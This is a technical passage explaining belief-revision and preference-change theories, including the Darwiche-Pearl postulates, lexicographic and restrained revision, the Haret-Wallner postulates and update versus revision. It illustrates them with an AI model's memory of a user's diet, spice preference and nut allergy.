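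Darwiche and Pearl therefore apply revision to belief states. A belief state includes the agent's current beliefs and whatever else determines its reaction to future information. Two belief states can agree on every belief and still differ. (A stored list copes better with this example than a belief set, because the conditional can remain in it as a separate entry.)

### Four postulates for a second revision

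In the table, E is a belief state, B(E) is its set of beliefs, and E * p * q is the result of revising E by p and then by q. Darwiche and Pearl proved that, for operations that satisfy the AGM postulates, each of their four postulates is equivalent to the condition in the last column.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | What happens to the order on learning p |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, then B(E * p * q) = B(E * q) | A more specific statement makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant. | Situations in which p is true keep their order among themselves. |
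| C2 | If q implies ¬p, then B(E * p * q) = B(E * q) | If the second statement contradicts the first, the agent ends up as if it had never heard the first. | Situations in which p is false keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If p ∈ B(E * q), then p ∈ B(E * p * q) | If the agent would believe p on learning q alone, it also does so after hearing p first. | If a situation with p true ranked above one with p false, it still does. |
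| C4 | If ¬p ∉ B(E * q), then ¬p ∉ B(E * p * q) | If the agent would not reject p on learning q alone, hearing p first doesn't make it do so. | If a situation with p true ranked at least as high as one with p false, it still does. |

Under C1, an assistant that hears "I don't eat pork" and then "I don't eat any meat" should end up with the same beliefs as if it had heard only the second statement. C3 and C4 prevent hearing a statement from making the assistant less inclined to believe it after learning something else. If learning that the user is training for a marathon would lead an assistant to believe that they want large breakfasts, it should still do so when the user has already asked for large breakfasts.

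C2 is the controversial postulate. It seems right in simple cases. For example, someone who says "I like jazz" and then "I don't like jazz" should end up with the same profile as someone who said only the second. C2 also settles the example of the two conditionals, because each assistant must end up as if it had never been told "vegetarian", with its own conditional intact. Jin and Thielscher note that C2 is inconsistent with the older formulation, in which a belief set determines its own ranking, and the same example shows why. They also prove that the amnesic memory, which discards everything when a new statement contradicts it, satisfies C1, C3 and C4. So C2 is the only one of the four postulates that rules out the amnesic memory.

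Together, the conditions let situations in which p is true rise relative to the others, while the order within each group stays the same. They don't specify how far those situations should rise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have made many proposals and disagree widely about which are adequate.

### Three ways to reorder the situations

Craig Boutilier's **natural revision** changes the order as little as possible. It moves the most plausible situations in which p is true to the top and leaves everything else where it was.

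Abhaya Nayak's **lexicographic revision** changes as much as the four postulates allow. It ranks every situation in which p is true above every situation in which p is false.

Booth and Meyer introduced **restrained revision**, which starts like natural revision but also breaks ties. If a situation where p is true and one where p is false were equally plausible before, the first now ranks higher.

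The three give different results when an assistant that knows nothing about a user hears "vegetarian", "likes spicy food" and "not vegetarian" in turn. Below, > means "is more plausible than" and = means "is as plausible as".

| After hearing | Natural | Lexicographic | Restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | all four tie | all four tie | all four tie |
| "vegetarian" | veg/spicy = veg/mild > meat/spicy = meat/mild | the same | the same |
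| "likes spicy food" | veg/spicy > veg/mild > meat/spicy = meat/mild | veg/spicy > meat/spicy > veg/mild > meat/mild | veg/spicy > veg/mild > meat/spicy > meat/mild |
| "not vegetarian" | meat/spicy = meat/mild > veg/spicy > veg/mild | meat/spicy > meat/mild > veg/spicy > veg/mild | meat/spicy > veg/spicy > veg/mild > meat/mild |

After two statements, all three assistants believe that the user is vegetarian and likes spicy food, but they rank the less plausible situations differently. When the user mentioned spicy food, natural revision raised veg/spicy and left the two meat situations tied. When the user turns out to eat meat, those two situations become equally plausible and rank highest, so the assistant using natural revision no longer has a view about spice. Lexicographic revision placed meat/spicy above meat/mild because it raises every situation with spicy food, and restrained revision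 did so by breaking the tie. The assistants using these two methods therefore believe that the user eats meat and likes spicy food.

Natural revision would have kept the taste for spice if the user had mentioned it before the diet. The assistant would have ranked meat/spicy above meat/mild from the first statement on, and later revisions would not have changed that ranking. A developer could therefore test the memory with one order of statements, find nothing wrong, and ship a fault that appears with the other order.

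### The independence condition

Darwiche and Pearl had criticised natural revision on similar grounds. In their example, someone sees an animal that looks like a bird, then sees that it is red, and then learns from an expert that it isn't a bird. Natural revision also drops the belief that the animal is red, although the expert said nothing about colour. Yet natural revision satisfies all four of their postulates. Jin and Thielscher trace this to a gap in the postulates, which preserve conditional beliefs that an agent already has but never require it to form new ones. An observer who sees that the animal is red should also come to believe that it would be red even if it weren't a bird.

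Jin and Thielscher, and independently Booth and Meyer, proposed the same remedy, now usually called independence:

If ¬p ∉ B(E * q), then p ∈ B(E * p * q).

Under the Independence postulate, an agent that learns p and then q should still believe p if learning q alone would not have led it to reject p. In terms of the agent's ranking of situations, if one where p is true ranked at least as high as one where p is false, it must rank strictly higher after the agent learns p. Independence implies C3 and C4. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son) lists it as another standard postulate alongside Darwiche and Pearl's four.

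In the worked sequence, p is "likes spicy food" and q is "not vegetarian". If an assistant had heard only "vegetarian" and then learned that the user eats meat, it would have no view about spice. Since it would not have rejected p, independence requires the assistant in the worked sequence to still believe p after learning q. Natural revision violates this condition because it leaves meat/spicy and meat/mild tied, while the other two operators satisfy it.

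Independence also means that repeating a statement can have an effect. Booth and Meyer observe that a statement can change the order even if the agent already believes it. If a user says again that they like spicy food, the entry stays the same but the belief may become harder to overturn, and a memory that responds with NOOP doesn't record that change.

Booth and Meyer also tighten the rule about wording. Darwiche and Pearl required two equivalent statements to produce the same beliefs but let them produce different orders, so the difference might appear only after the next revision. Booth and Meyer require the same order too. A tester comparing paraphrases therefore needs to send each memory at least one more message before deciding that the paraphrases have the same effect.

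### Where restrained and lexicographic revision go wrong

The running dialogue continues with S5, "I never liked it". We take this to mean only that the user doesn't like spicy food, and apply it to the last row of the table. Under natural and lexicographic revision, the most plausible remaining situation is meat/mild, which is correct. Under restrained revision it is veg/mild, so the assistant goes back to concluding that the user is vegetarian after hearing only that they dislike spicy food.

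Booth and Meyer say that two statements *counteract* if, given what the agent believes before hearing either, learning each would lead it to reject the other. Before S4, the assistant believed that the user was vegetarian and liked spicy food. Learning that the user ate meat would have left the belief about spice in place, and learning that they disliked spice would have left the belief about diet in place, so the two statements counteract. When one follows the other, restrained revision discards the earlier one completely. The same happens whenever an assistant holds two beliefs, would keep either one if it lost the other, and then hears both corrected in succession, which is common in a preference memory.

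Independence doesn't prevent this, because an assistant that hadn't yet heard S4 would have rejected "eats meat" on hearing S5. Nayak and colleagues had used a case of the same form, a singing bird that turns out to be neither singing nor a bird, to argue for a stronger condition, recalcitrance, which requires an agent to keep believing an earlier statement after accepting a later one unless the two are logically inconsistent. Lexicographic revision satisfies it. Jin and Thielscher reply that the agent might have believed very firmly that anything that doesn't sing is a bird, and could then reasonably return to "bird". That is possible, but it is hard to imagine a user whose dislike of chillies is strong evidence of vegetarianism.

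Recalcitrance also has a drawback, because it favours newer statements however weak their support. An example adapted from Booth and Meyer shows this. A user says "I'm allergic to nuts". The assistant later accepts that anyone with this allergy avoids Thai restaurants, then learns that the user doesn't avoid them. Lexicographic revision keeps the two newer statements, which together imply that the user has no nut allergy. Restrained revision gives up the generalisation and keeps the belief that the user is allergic. Booth and Meyer prove that under restrained revision an agent keeps all its existing beliefs through a series of statements, provided that none of the statements contradicts those beliefs on its own.

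Lexicographic revision looks like the better choice for most preference memories. If the assistant starts out knowing nothing and each statement answers a single yes/no question, lexicographic revision keeps the latest answer to each question, as a slot does. Problems arise when a statement links two questions, so a developer who uses it should be wary of letting the system store generalisations, especially those the model has inferred. Booth and Meyer would prefer a principled way of choosing an operator to suit the context over a single operator for all cases.

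### How C2 loses the nut allergy

The main counterexample to C2 comes from Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez. An electric circuit contains an adder and a multiplier. Someone with no information about the circuit learns that both work, and then learns that the adder doesn't. C2 requires them to stop believing that the multiplier works, even though they have no reason to.

S1 and S4 have the same form. If the assistant takes in "vegetarian and allergic to nuts" as one statement, "eats meat" contradicts it, because a conjunction is false if either part is. C2 therefore requires the assistant to end up as if it had never heard S1. All three operators give the same result.

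| After hearing | Order |
|---|---|
| nothing | all four tie |
| "vegetarian and allergic" | veg/allergic > veg/not allergic = meat/allergic = meat/not allergic |
| "eats meat" | meat/allergic = meat/not allergic > veg/allergic > veg/not allergic |

The assistant now has no view about the allergy. The result is worse if it starts from a more realistic assumption. Most people have no nut allergy, so an assistant might assume that a new user has none until told otherwise. C2 then returns the assistant to that assumption, so it believes that the user can eat nuts.

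Splitting S1 into two entries is the obvious remedy, but it is reliable only if the operator also satisfies independence. Jin and Thielscher observe that someone who learned about the adder and the multiplier in succession would still believe that the multiplier works, because of independence. If the assistant starts with no views and hears "vegetarian", "allergic" and "eats meat" in that order, the sequence has the same structure as the one about spicy food. Lexicographic and restrained revision keep the allergy, but natural revision loses it unless the extraction step happens to list the allergy before the diet.

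Even independence isn't enough if the assistant begins by assuming that there is no allergy. Had it heard only "vegetarian" and then "eats meat", it would have gone on making that assumption, so independence doesn't apply. Under restrained revision the orders are as follows:

- Start: veg/not allergic = meat/not allergic > veg/allergic = meat/allergic.
- After "vegetarian": veg/not allergic > meat/not allergic > veg/allergic > meat/allergic.
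- After "allergic": veg/allergic > veg/not allergic > meat/not allergic > meat/allergic.
- After "eats meat", meat/not allergic moves to the top.

The user stated the allergy separately and never withdrew it, but the assistant now believes the user doesn't have it. Lexicographic revision keeps the belief in the allergy here too.

### Replies to the counterexample

Some theorists give up C2. Samir Chopra and colleagues recommend a weaker rule, under which the agent must treat a statement as unheard only if the next statement is its exact negation: B(E * ¬p * p) = B(E * p). "Eats meat" is not the exact negation of "vegetarian and allergic", so this rule permits but doesn't require the assistant to keep the allergy in memory.

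Jin and Thielscher defend C2 by asking why learning p should give a reason to reorder the situations in which p is false if it gives no reason to reorder those in which p is true. They add that C2 concerns a single, indivisible piece of information. Some conjunctions are indivisible in this way. Suppose an assistant imports a profile that reads "vegetarian, nut allergy" and the user then says that they have always eaten meat. The most likely explanation is that the profile belongs to somebody else, so the assistant should doubt the allergy as well. But when users describe themselves in one sentence, "and" usually joins two facts that can change separately.

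The counterexample also creates a problem for the specification based on the AGM postulates, which included Parikh's condition that news about one subject should leave beliefs about unrelated subjects unchanged. After S1 the assistant has one belief about diet and another about nuts. Because "eats meat" concerns only diet, Parikh's condition requires the assistant to keep its belief about the allergy, but C2 requires it to give that belief up. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis, 2019) shows that C2 conflicts with Parikh's condition in general, and that independence does too. A developer therefore can't add the rules for repeated revision to the earlier list without deciding which rules to weaken. Parikh's condition seems more important to keep for a memory that holds allergies alongside tastes.

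### Revising by several statements at once

*Parallel Belief Revision* (Delgrande and Jin, 2008) keeps C2 for single statements but also lets an agent revise by a set of sentences. Revising by the set {vegetarian, allergic} is different from revising by "vegetarian and allergic", because if the agent later learns that some members of the set are false, it still believes the others.

Both kinds of revision lead to the same beliefs at first and differ only in the order underneath. Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, give a method for working that order out. Applied to S1 from a state of ignorance, it runs as follows:

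1. Revise by each member of the set separately. "Vegetarian" puts both vegetarian situations above both meat situations, and "allergic" puts both allergic situations above the other two.
2. Merge the two orders. In the simplest version, everything on the top level of either order goes on the top level of the new one. The procedure then deletes those situations from both orders and repeats. Here the top level contains the three situations in which at least one of the statements is true, with meat/not allergic below them.
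3. Revise the merged order by the conjunction, so that the agent believes every member of the set. This lifts veg/allergic to the top.

The result is veg/allergic > veg/not allergic = meat/allergic > meat/not allergic. When the user says "I eat meat again", meat/allergic ranks first, so the assistant keeps the allergy. This holds for any of the three operators in the first step, and the extraction step can't put the entries in the wrong order because there is no first or second entry. Starting from the assumption that the user has no allergy produces the same final order, so this version also succeeds where restrained revision failed.

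C2 needs restating for sets. Dongmo Zhang had proposed treating a whole set as unheard if later information contradicts any part of it, which would lose the allergy again. Chandler and Booth's version applies only if the later information contradicts every member. They accept another of Delgrande and Jin's conditions, under which, if one situation makes true every member of the set that a second does, revising by the set must not worsen the first situation's position relative to the second.

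They reject a further condition, under which the remaining members of a set always survive if they are logically consistent with the new information. Suppose a user says "I'm vegetarian and I take iron tablets", and the assistant already believes that this user would take the tablets only while avoiding meat. If the user later says "I eat meat again", the assistant should stop believing that they take the tablets, even though eating meat and taking iron are consistent. Chandler and Booth's method can produce this result if the starting order ranks eating meat while taking the tablets as less plausible than the other three combinations, which tie. The assistant then concludes that the user doesn't take the tablets if the first step uses natural or restrained revision, and ends up with no view about them if it uses lexicographic revision.

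Parallel revision suits preference memories fairly well, because an extraction step that splits one message into several short facts already produces a set. The system would have to keep those facts together as one input. A pipeline that chooses ADD, UPDATE or NOOP for each fact separately processes them as a sequence instead.

### What a system would have to store

A list of current entries doesn't contain the plausibility order or the information needed to rebuild it, so a system that followed any of these rules would have to store more than that list.

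The assistant could store the whole order over situations, but for forty yes/no questions that would take about a terabyte per user, and every new statement could change a large part of it. Even a complete order may not be enough. Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision use only an order, but Aravanis shows that Darwiche and Pearl's postulates also allow ways of revising that no such order can represent.

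The alternative is to store the inputs. Daniel Lehmann, and later Konieczny and Pino Pérez, treated a belief state as the sequence of statements the agent has received. To revise, the agent adds the new statement to the end, and it works out what to believe when it needs to. Jin and Thielscher report that the basic version of Konieczny and Pino Pérez's operator is equivalent to lexicographic revision. To work out its beliefs, an assistant that started with no views begins with the newest statement, goes back through the history, and keeps each older statement that is consistent with everything kept so far. In the running sequence, the assistant keeps "not vegetarian", then "likes spicy food", and skips "vegetarian".

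Five hundred statements require 499 consistency checks. Each check is hard in the worst case, though short statements about separate subjects are usually easy to compare. Jin and Thielscher describe a method that needs less computation, using their own operator, which assigns numerical ranks to situations. They had already shown how to run it on a list of entries and found it less complex than most well-known operators. Still, Almeida and Casals find that the AGM tradition offers developers little guidance on data structures or algorithms.

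Delgrande's *Revising by an Inconsistent Set of Formulas* goes further and treats the whole history as one set, which may contradict itself. The largest consistent parts of the set are the candidates for belief, and the agent's ranking determines how plausible each is. Because a set has no order, the ranking or dates attached to the statements would have to show that "I eat meat again" came after "I'm vegetarian".

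Keeping the history takes much less space, since it is only text. But the history must record what the user said, including which facts arrived together. A system loses part of this record if it overwrites old entries, or merges them into summaries and deletes the originals. Lexicographic revision needs the lost entries when an overwritten statement also contained information about another subject, as S1 does about nuts. It would never need them if each statement concerned only one question.

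## The case for a separate theory of preference change

The rules for repeated revision work best when each statement answers a single yes/no question. Many statements about taste are comparisons instead, and the main rule in the logic of comparisons is transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A new comparison can therefore conflict with two earlier ones taken together. If an assistant has ranked an arthouse film above a biopic and the biopic above a comedy, and the user then says "I'd rather watch the comedy than the arthouse film", the assistant can't keep both of its earlier comparisons. Some theorists therefore want separate postulates for preferences. In their view, a preference is a comparison or follows from someone's priorities, and the theory should start from the logic of comparisons.

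### Changes of taste and changes of belief

Sven Ove Hansson applied the AGM method to preferences in 1995. He distinguished four kinds of change, which Alechina, Liu and Logan list in *Efficient minimal preference change*. Someone can acquire a preference (revision), lose one (contraction), start considering a new option (addition) or stop considering an old one (subtraction). The last two have no counterpart in belief revision as described so far. When a restaurant closes, for example, an assistant should drop it from the options without concluding that the user has changed their mind about the others.

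Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, describes how Hansson's revision works. A set of possible rankings represents a person's preferences, and the person holds a preference if every ranking in the set includes it. Revising by a new preference replaces the old rankings with ones that include it and otherwise differ from them as little as possible, measured by the number of comparisons that appear in one ranking but not the other. Rankings therefore correspond to open situations in the theory of belief.

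Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for keeping preference changes small. Working out and living with new preferences takes effort, old preferences preserve the results of past reasoning, and people need stable preferences for long-term plans and a sense of who they are. The user, rather than the assistant, has to make the effort to overcome a craving, so that part of the first reason doesn't apply to an assistant's memory. The second reason does apply, because the assistant may have no other record of why the user settled on a preference.

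Hansson's model covers changes in taste not caused by beliefs. Lang and van der Torre study preferences that change because beliefs do. They give an agent two rankings of situations, one by plausibility and one by desirability. On one of their definitions, the agent wants something if the most plausible situation with it is more desirable than the most plausible situation without it. New information alters only the plausibility ranking, but that can change what the agent wants.

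They then ask what conditions such changes should meet. One candidate is that learning something the agent already believed shouldn't change what it wants. The table shows a version of their counterexample based on Friday's dinner, where 1 is the most plausible or most desirable. The assistant already believes that the boss will pay, and the user confirms it.

| Situation | Plausibility before | Plausibility after | Desirability |
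|---|---|---|---|
| steakhouse, boss pays | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| steakhouse, user pays | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| bistro, user pays | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| bistro, boss pays | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Before it receives confirmation that the boss is paying, the assistant compares the steakhouse at the boss's expense with the bistro at the user's, and concludes that the user wants the steakhouse. Lexicographic revision then ranks every situation in which the boss pays above every situation in which the boss doesn't, so the assistant assumes that the boss would pay at the bistro too and concludes that the user wants to go there. This is correct if the boss would pay anywhere, but not if the boss is paying only because they chose the steakhouse. Natural revision leaves the plausibility ranking unchanged, because the boss already pays in the most plausible situation. Lexicographic revision looked like the better choice for most preference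 memories, but it has a drawback when the assistant uses its beliefs to infer what the user wants.

*Preference, priorities and belief* (2009) derives preferences over objects from priorities among their properties. Lang and van der Torre repeat Fenrong Liu's example of Alice, who is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery. An assistant that stored her priorities could re-rank every flat by changing one entry, instead of having to revise stored comparisons between flats one at a time.

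### Which comparison to drop

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, give the most detailed set of postulates for comparisons. Their method starts with a ranking without ties and must accept new comparisons, which may cover only some of the items. The old and new comparisons conflict if together they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The method breaks the cycle by dropping old comparisons, choosing only among those between neighbours in the ranking. It assumes that the person stated these explicitly and that the rest follow by transitivity.

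A later paper by the same pair, *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, illustrates the problem with a streaming service. The service ranks an arthouse film above a biopic and the biopic above a comedy. The user then says the comedy is better than the arthouse film, which creates a cycle. Three full rankings of the three films put the comedy above the arthouse film.

| Revised ranking | Old neighbour comparison kept | Pairs reversed |
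|---|---|---|
| comedy > arthouse > biopic | arthouse > biopic | 2 |
| biopic > comedy > arthouse | biopic > comedy | 2 |
| comedy > biopic > arthouse | none | 3 |

The last ranking changes more than it needs to. The other two reverse the same number of pairs, so the service has to treat one of the old comparisons as firmer to choose between them. If it picks the first ranking, it acts as though the user's preference for arthouse over biopic was stronger than their preference for biopic over comedy.

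The general procedure takes such a ranking of comparisons as given:

1. Start with the new comparisons and add everything from the old and new comparisons together that isn't part of a cycle.
2. Go through the remaining neighbour comparisons from firmest to weakest, and add each one unless it would complete a cycle.
3. Where several comparisons are equally firm, add all of them or none.

If the service treats both old comparisons as equally firm, it drops both. That leaves the comedy ranked above the arthouse film and the biopic unranked. If it treats comparisons nearer the top of the list as firmer, the new order is comedy, arthouse film, biopic.

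Haret and Wallner give four postulates that describe this behaviour without reference to the procedure. In the table, π is the old ranking, o is the new set of comparisons, π ▷ o is the result, and a raised plus sign means adding every comparison that follows by transitivity.

| Postulate | Condition | AGM counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | π ▷ o consists of o, some neighbour comparisons from π and what follows from them, without a cycle. | Closure, Success, inclusion, consistency |
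| P2 | π ▷ o keeps every comparison in (π ∪ o)⁺ that is not part of a cycle. | Vacuity |
| P3 | π ▷ (o₁ ∪ o₂)⁺ ⊆ ((π ▷ o₁) ∪ o₂)⁺ | Superexpansion |
| P4 | If ((π ▷ o₁) ∪ o₂)⁺ has no cycle, it is included in π ▷ (o₁ ∪ o₂)⁺. | Subexpansion |

P1 is stricter than the AGM postulates it replaces. Suppose the service concludes that the comedy beats both other films but does not rank the arthouse film against the biopic. "Comedy over biopic" follows from "comedy over arthouse" and "arthouse over biopic", and the service has just dropped the second premise. P1 forbids keeping the conclusion without that premise. A preference memory makes the same mistake when it keeps a derived entry after removing the statements that supported it.

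P3 and P4 need a restriction that has no parallel in the AGM postulates. Suppose the service ranks an arthouse film, a biopic, a comedy and a drama in that order, and considers "arthouse over biopic" the firmest comparison and "comedy over drama" the weakest. If the user says that the drama beats the arthouse film, the service drops "comedy over drama" to avoid a cycle. If the user instead says that both the drama and the comedy beat the arthouse film, the service keeps "arthouse over biopic" and has to drop "biopic over comedy", which would complete a shorter cycle. Dropping "biopic over comedy" also breaks the longer cycle, so "comedy over drama" survives although it was the weakest of the three. This violates P3, even though the service has done nothing unreasonable.

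Haret and Wallner therefore apply P3 and P4 only to "coordinated" statements, meaning that the second statement doesn't rule out any combination of old comparisons that was compatible with the first (apart from those it settles directly). The superexpansion test compares receiving statements together with receiving them one after another. It needs the same restriction when the memory holds rankings, or it will report faults that aren't there.

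With this restriction, they prove that an operation satisfies the four postulates exactly when some ranking of the neighbour comparisons produces it by the procedure above. A rational system therefore acts as if it had preferences among the user's comparisons, and a tester can find out what these preferences are. To learn whether a system holds "arthouse over biopic" more firmly than "comedy over drama", the tester tells it that the biopic beats the comedy and the drama beats the arthouse film. At most one of the two old comparisons can survive. The later paper proves a similar theorem for systems that must always return a complete ranking; these systems need a ranking of comparisons without ties.

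Like the AGM postulates, the theorem requires a ranking, which the developer has to find. The streaming service has no evidence about which of its two comparisons the user feels more strongly about, so it might do better to ask them.

### Preferences in conversation

Users rarely give an assistant a complete ranking. *Commitments to Preferences in Dialogue* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2011) studies recorded conversations in which two people arrange a meeting, and reports that 10% of the moves revise or correct an earlier preference. Its rules for tracking these changes depend on what a sentence does in the conversation. If a speaker offers the 27th, then remembers a seminar and rules that date out, the refusal replaces the offer. But if two speakers have agreed on a week and one says "that week is not going to work", the rules stop treating that week as an assumption behind what the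 speakers say next, without recording a preference against it. A speaker who proposes Monday shows that Monday is acceptable, but may prefer another day.

The researchers compared their rules with the judgements of three annotators on 75 segments from three new dialogues. The rules matched the annotators' judgements about which preferences a segment expressed 75.6% of the time on average, and the annotators agreed with one another 77.9% of the time. For corrections, the figures were 85.7% and 81%. On this small sample, the rules did about as well as people. But the rules require a description of how each sentence relates to earlier ones, which a working system would first have to extract.

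The paper also criticises dialogue systems that store goals as values in slots. Such a system records "I want to go to the mall to eat something" as two separate wishes, so it may still help the user get to the mall after they have eaten. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, store the dependence between wishes in a conditional preference network, or CP-net. A CP-net lists which value the person prefers for each feature of an outcome, and which other features that preference depends on. For example, a traveller might prefer flying by day to flying overnight, and want a stopover by day but a direct flight at night.

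When a new preference contradicts the network, their method looks for the repair that changes the fewest entries. If several repairs tie, it gives up preferences that depend on others before preferences that others depend on. If a tie remains, it keeps only what the tied repairs have in common. For the three films, this leaves just "comedy over arthouse", as Haret and Wallner's procedure does when both old comparisons are equally firm. Cadilhac and colleagues show that the method satisfies Success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality. They deliberately leave out closure because knowledge of a person's preferences is usually incomplete.

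### Giving up a comparison

Someone may also withdraw a preference without replacing it. Alechina and colleagues define a minimal contraction as one that removes the fewest comparisons possible. In their example, Alice ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas, and learns that bananas are much healthier than apples. Before she can put bananas above apples, she has to give up "apples over bananas". That comparison also follows from "apples over pears" and "pears over bananas", and from "apples over oranges" and "oranges over bananas". She must therefore remove a comparison from each of these pairs as well, which makes three in all.

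In general, contracting a preference between two items removes one comparison, plus one more for each item ranked between them. This lets the researchers state minimal change as an exact postulate, C-Minimality, which fixes that number. They prove that C-Minimality and five familiar postulates together characterise minimal contraction. Rott's objection that minimal change can't be defined by comparing sets of changed beliefs doesn't apply here, because a finite set of comparisons can be counted.

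Counting lost comparisons doesn't determine which ones Alice should give up, because two options each remove three. If she cuts the links from apples to the fruits in between, apples fall to the bottom once she adds the new preference. If she cuts the links from those fruits to bananas, bananas rise to the top. The published algorithm always cuts the links to the lower item, so it puts bananas on top regardless of which result Alice would choose.

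The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of items, but removing several comparisons at once is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A choice that is harmless for one removal can be wasteful for the next. Suppose a user prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, and then withdraws "tea over cocoa" and "tea over coffee". Removing just those two is enough, but if the system handles "tea over cocoa" first, the algorithm also cuts "coffee over cocoa" to break the chain, which the user never withdrew. Alechina and colleagues give a fast method for sets of comparisons that don't interfere with one another in this way.

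### Comparisons and constraints in the running dialogue

None of the five statements in the running dialogue explicitly compares two things. "I like spicy food" comes closest. Cadilhac and colleagues' rules turn "I want X" into a preference for having X over not having it, and a memory could similarly store "spicy over mild, other things being equal". That stored preference doesn't settle whether the user would choose a spicy tofu dish over a mild mushroom risotto.

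The nut allergy is a strict constraint, and storing it as a preference would be dangerous. In the CP-net logic that Cadilhac and colleagues use, violating more preferences is worse than violating fewer. Suppose a memory contains "no nuts over nuts", "spicy over mild" and "cheap over expensive". A cheap, spicy curry with cashews violates one of these, and a mild, expensive risotto violates two, so the assistant recommends the curry. Making the other preferences depend on the allergy doesn't help, because dependence only breaks ties. An assistant should rule out dishes with nuts first and rank what is left. The 2011 paper allows for this by separating acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones before considering preferences among the acceptable ones.

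"I'm vegetarian" also rules dishes out, but the user can lift this constraint, and it need not reflect their tastes. Cadilhac and colleagues mention people who give up meat for their health, miss bacon at first and later lose the taste for it. For such a person, "vegetables over meat" would be false in the first months and true later, though the diet stayed the same. For the same reason, a user who says "I eat meat again" has lifted the constraint but hasn't said that they now prefer meat to vegetables. The assistant should stop excluding meat and leave any stored comparison between the two unchanged.

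The steakhouse request shows that a steakhouse is acceptable on Friday, just as proposing Monday shows that Monday is acceptable. To store more than that, the assistant can use a conditional entry such as "when the boss is choosing, a steakhouse is fine", which leaves the user's ordinary preferences unchanged. S5 corrects a belief, so it falls outside the theory of preference change. A theory of comparisons is more useful when users rank things, such as airlines, films or hotel locations.

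### The reply from belief revision

A defender of ordinary belief revision can argue that an assistant doesn't need a second theory, even for rankings, because its memory holds beliefs about preferences. Transitivity can be a belief that the assistant never gives up. Three films then have six possible rankings without ties, and the assistant can treat each ranking as a situation and order these situations by plausibility.

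The first of two models in Haret and Wallner's later paper supports this reply. It applies Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of the AGM postulates to rankings instead of situations, and the representation theorem still holds, with nearly the same proof. If the service considers a ranking less plausible the more pairs it reverses, "comedy over arthouse" leaves two possible rankings, comedy > arthouse > biopic and biopic > comedy > arthouse.

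Haret and Wallner regard this result as a problem, because no list of comparisons is true in exactly those two rankings. They prove that the problem arises for every distance measure that meets four mild conditions. But a memory that stores sentences can also record "arthouse over biopic, or biopic over comedy". If the user later says that the biopic beats the arthouse film, the assistant can then infer that it beats the comedy too, which it couldn't do if the memory held only "comedy over arthouse".

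The reply is convincing for what an assistant believes, but a separate theory of comparisons needs far less information. For ten films, belief revision requires a plausibility order over all 3,628,800 possible rankings, while Haret and Wallner's procedure needs only a ranking of the nine comparisons between films that are adjacent in a ranking.

Neither theory specifies which entries are constraints. "The user is allergic to nuts" is an ordinary belief, and revising it correctly doesn't stop the assistant from recommending cashews. To prevent that, the developer has to mark the entry as one that excludes dishes and make sure the assistant checks it before ranking anything.

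## The case for dating preferences instead of correcting them

The approaches described so far resolve a conflict by choosing which belief or comparison to give up. On another view, most conflicts in a preference memory can be resolved by dating the entries, without giving up either one. "I'm vegetarian" was true in January and "I eat meat again" is true in June, so they contradict each other only if the memory doesn't record when each was true. The assistant should keep the old entry and add an end date to it.

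S5 is different because the entry about spicy food was false from the start. Giving it an end date would falsely record that the user once liked spicy food. So a memory that dates its entries still has to distinguish changes in preference from corrections of errors.

### What update does differently

Katsuno and Mendelzon mean update to handle changes and revision to handle corrections. In their chapter of Gärdenfors's 1992 collection, they illustrate a change with the database command "increase Joe's salary by 5%". The old salary was correct until the raise. They observe that most changes to databases are like this.

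Suppose a friend tells the assistant that the user is either vegetarian or teetotal, but not both, and can't remember which. The user could be a vegetarian who drinks or a meat-eater who doesn't. The assistant then learns that the user is teetotal. If this describes the same period as the friend's remark, the assistant should revise its beliefs by ruling out the first possibility and concluding that the user is not vegetarian.

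Now suppose that the user has just stopped drinking. The friend's remark was about how things were before, and it doesn't rule out a user who is now both vegetarian and teetotal. Update takes each open situation separately and works out what it would have become:

| Open before | After the user becomes teetotal |
|---|---|
| vegetarian, drinks | vegetarian, teetotal |
| eats meat, teetotal | eats meat, teetotal |

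The assistant now believes that the user is teetotal and has no view about diet. It has also given up "not both".

Revision uses one plausibility order for the whole state of belief, while update gives each situation its own order, which ranks the situations it could turn into and always puts the situation itself first. For the vegetarian who drinks, "vegetarian, teetotal" ranks above "eats meat, teetotal" because people who give up alcohol don't usually start eating meat at the same time. Update's orders may also leave some outcomes unranked against each other.

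*Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) restates Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for belief sets. Closure, success, extensionality and superexpansion are the same as in the AGM list. The table gives the other five, where K ⋄ p is the result of updating K by p.

| Condition | In words | Compared with AGM revision |
|---|---|---|
| If p ∈ K, then K ⋄ p = K | News that the agent already believed changes nothing. | Weaker than vacuity |
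| If K and p are consistent, so is K ⋄ p | Consistent news doesn't make consistent beliefs contradictory. | Weaker, because revision also repairs beliefs that were already contradictory |
| If q ∈ K ⋄ p and p ∈ K ⋄ q, then K ⋄ p = K ⋄ q | If each of two statements would lead the agent to believe the other, they have the same effect. | Also true of revision |
| If K answers every question, K ⋄ (p ∨ q) ⊆ Cn((K ⋄ p) ∪ (K ⋄ q)) | An agent with no open questions concludes nothing from "p or q" beyond what follows from its conclusions from p and from q combined. | Also true of revision |
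| If K is consistent, K ⋄ p = ⋂ (Cn(w) ⋄ p) for all w in [K] | The agent updates each open situation separately and believes only what the results have in common. | Revision can violate it |

The example shows why vacuity had to be weakened. "Teetotal" contradicts nothing the assistant believes, so vacuity would require it to keep "not both" and conclude that the user eats meat.

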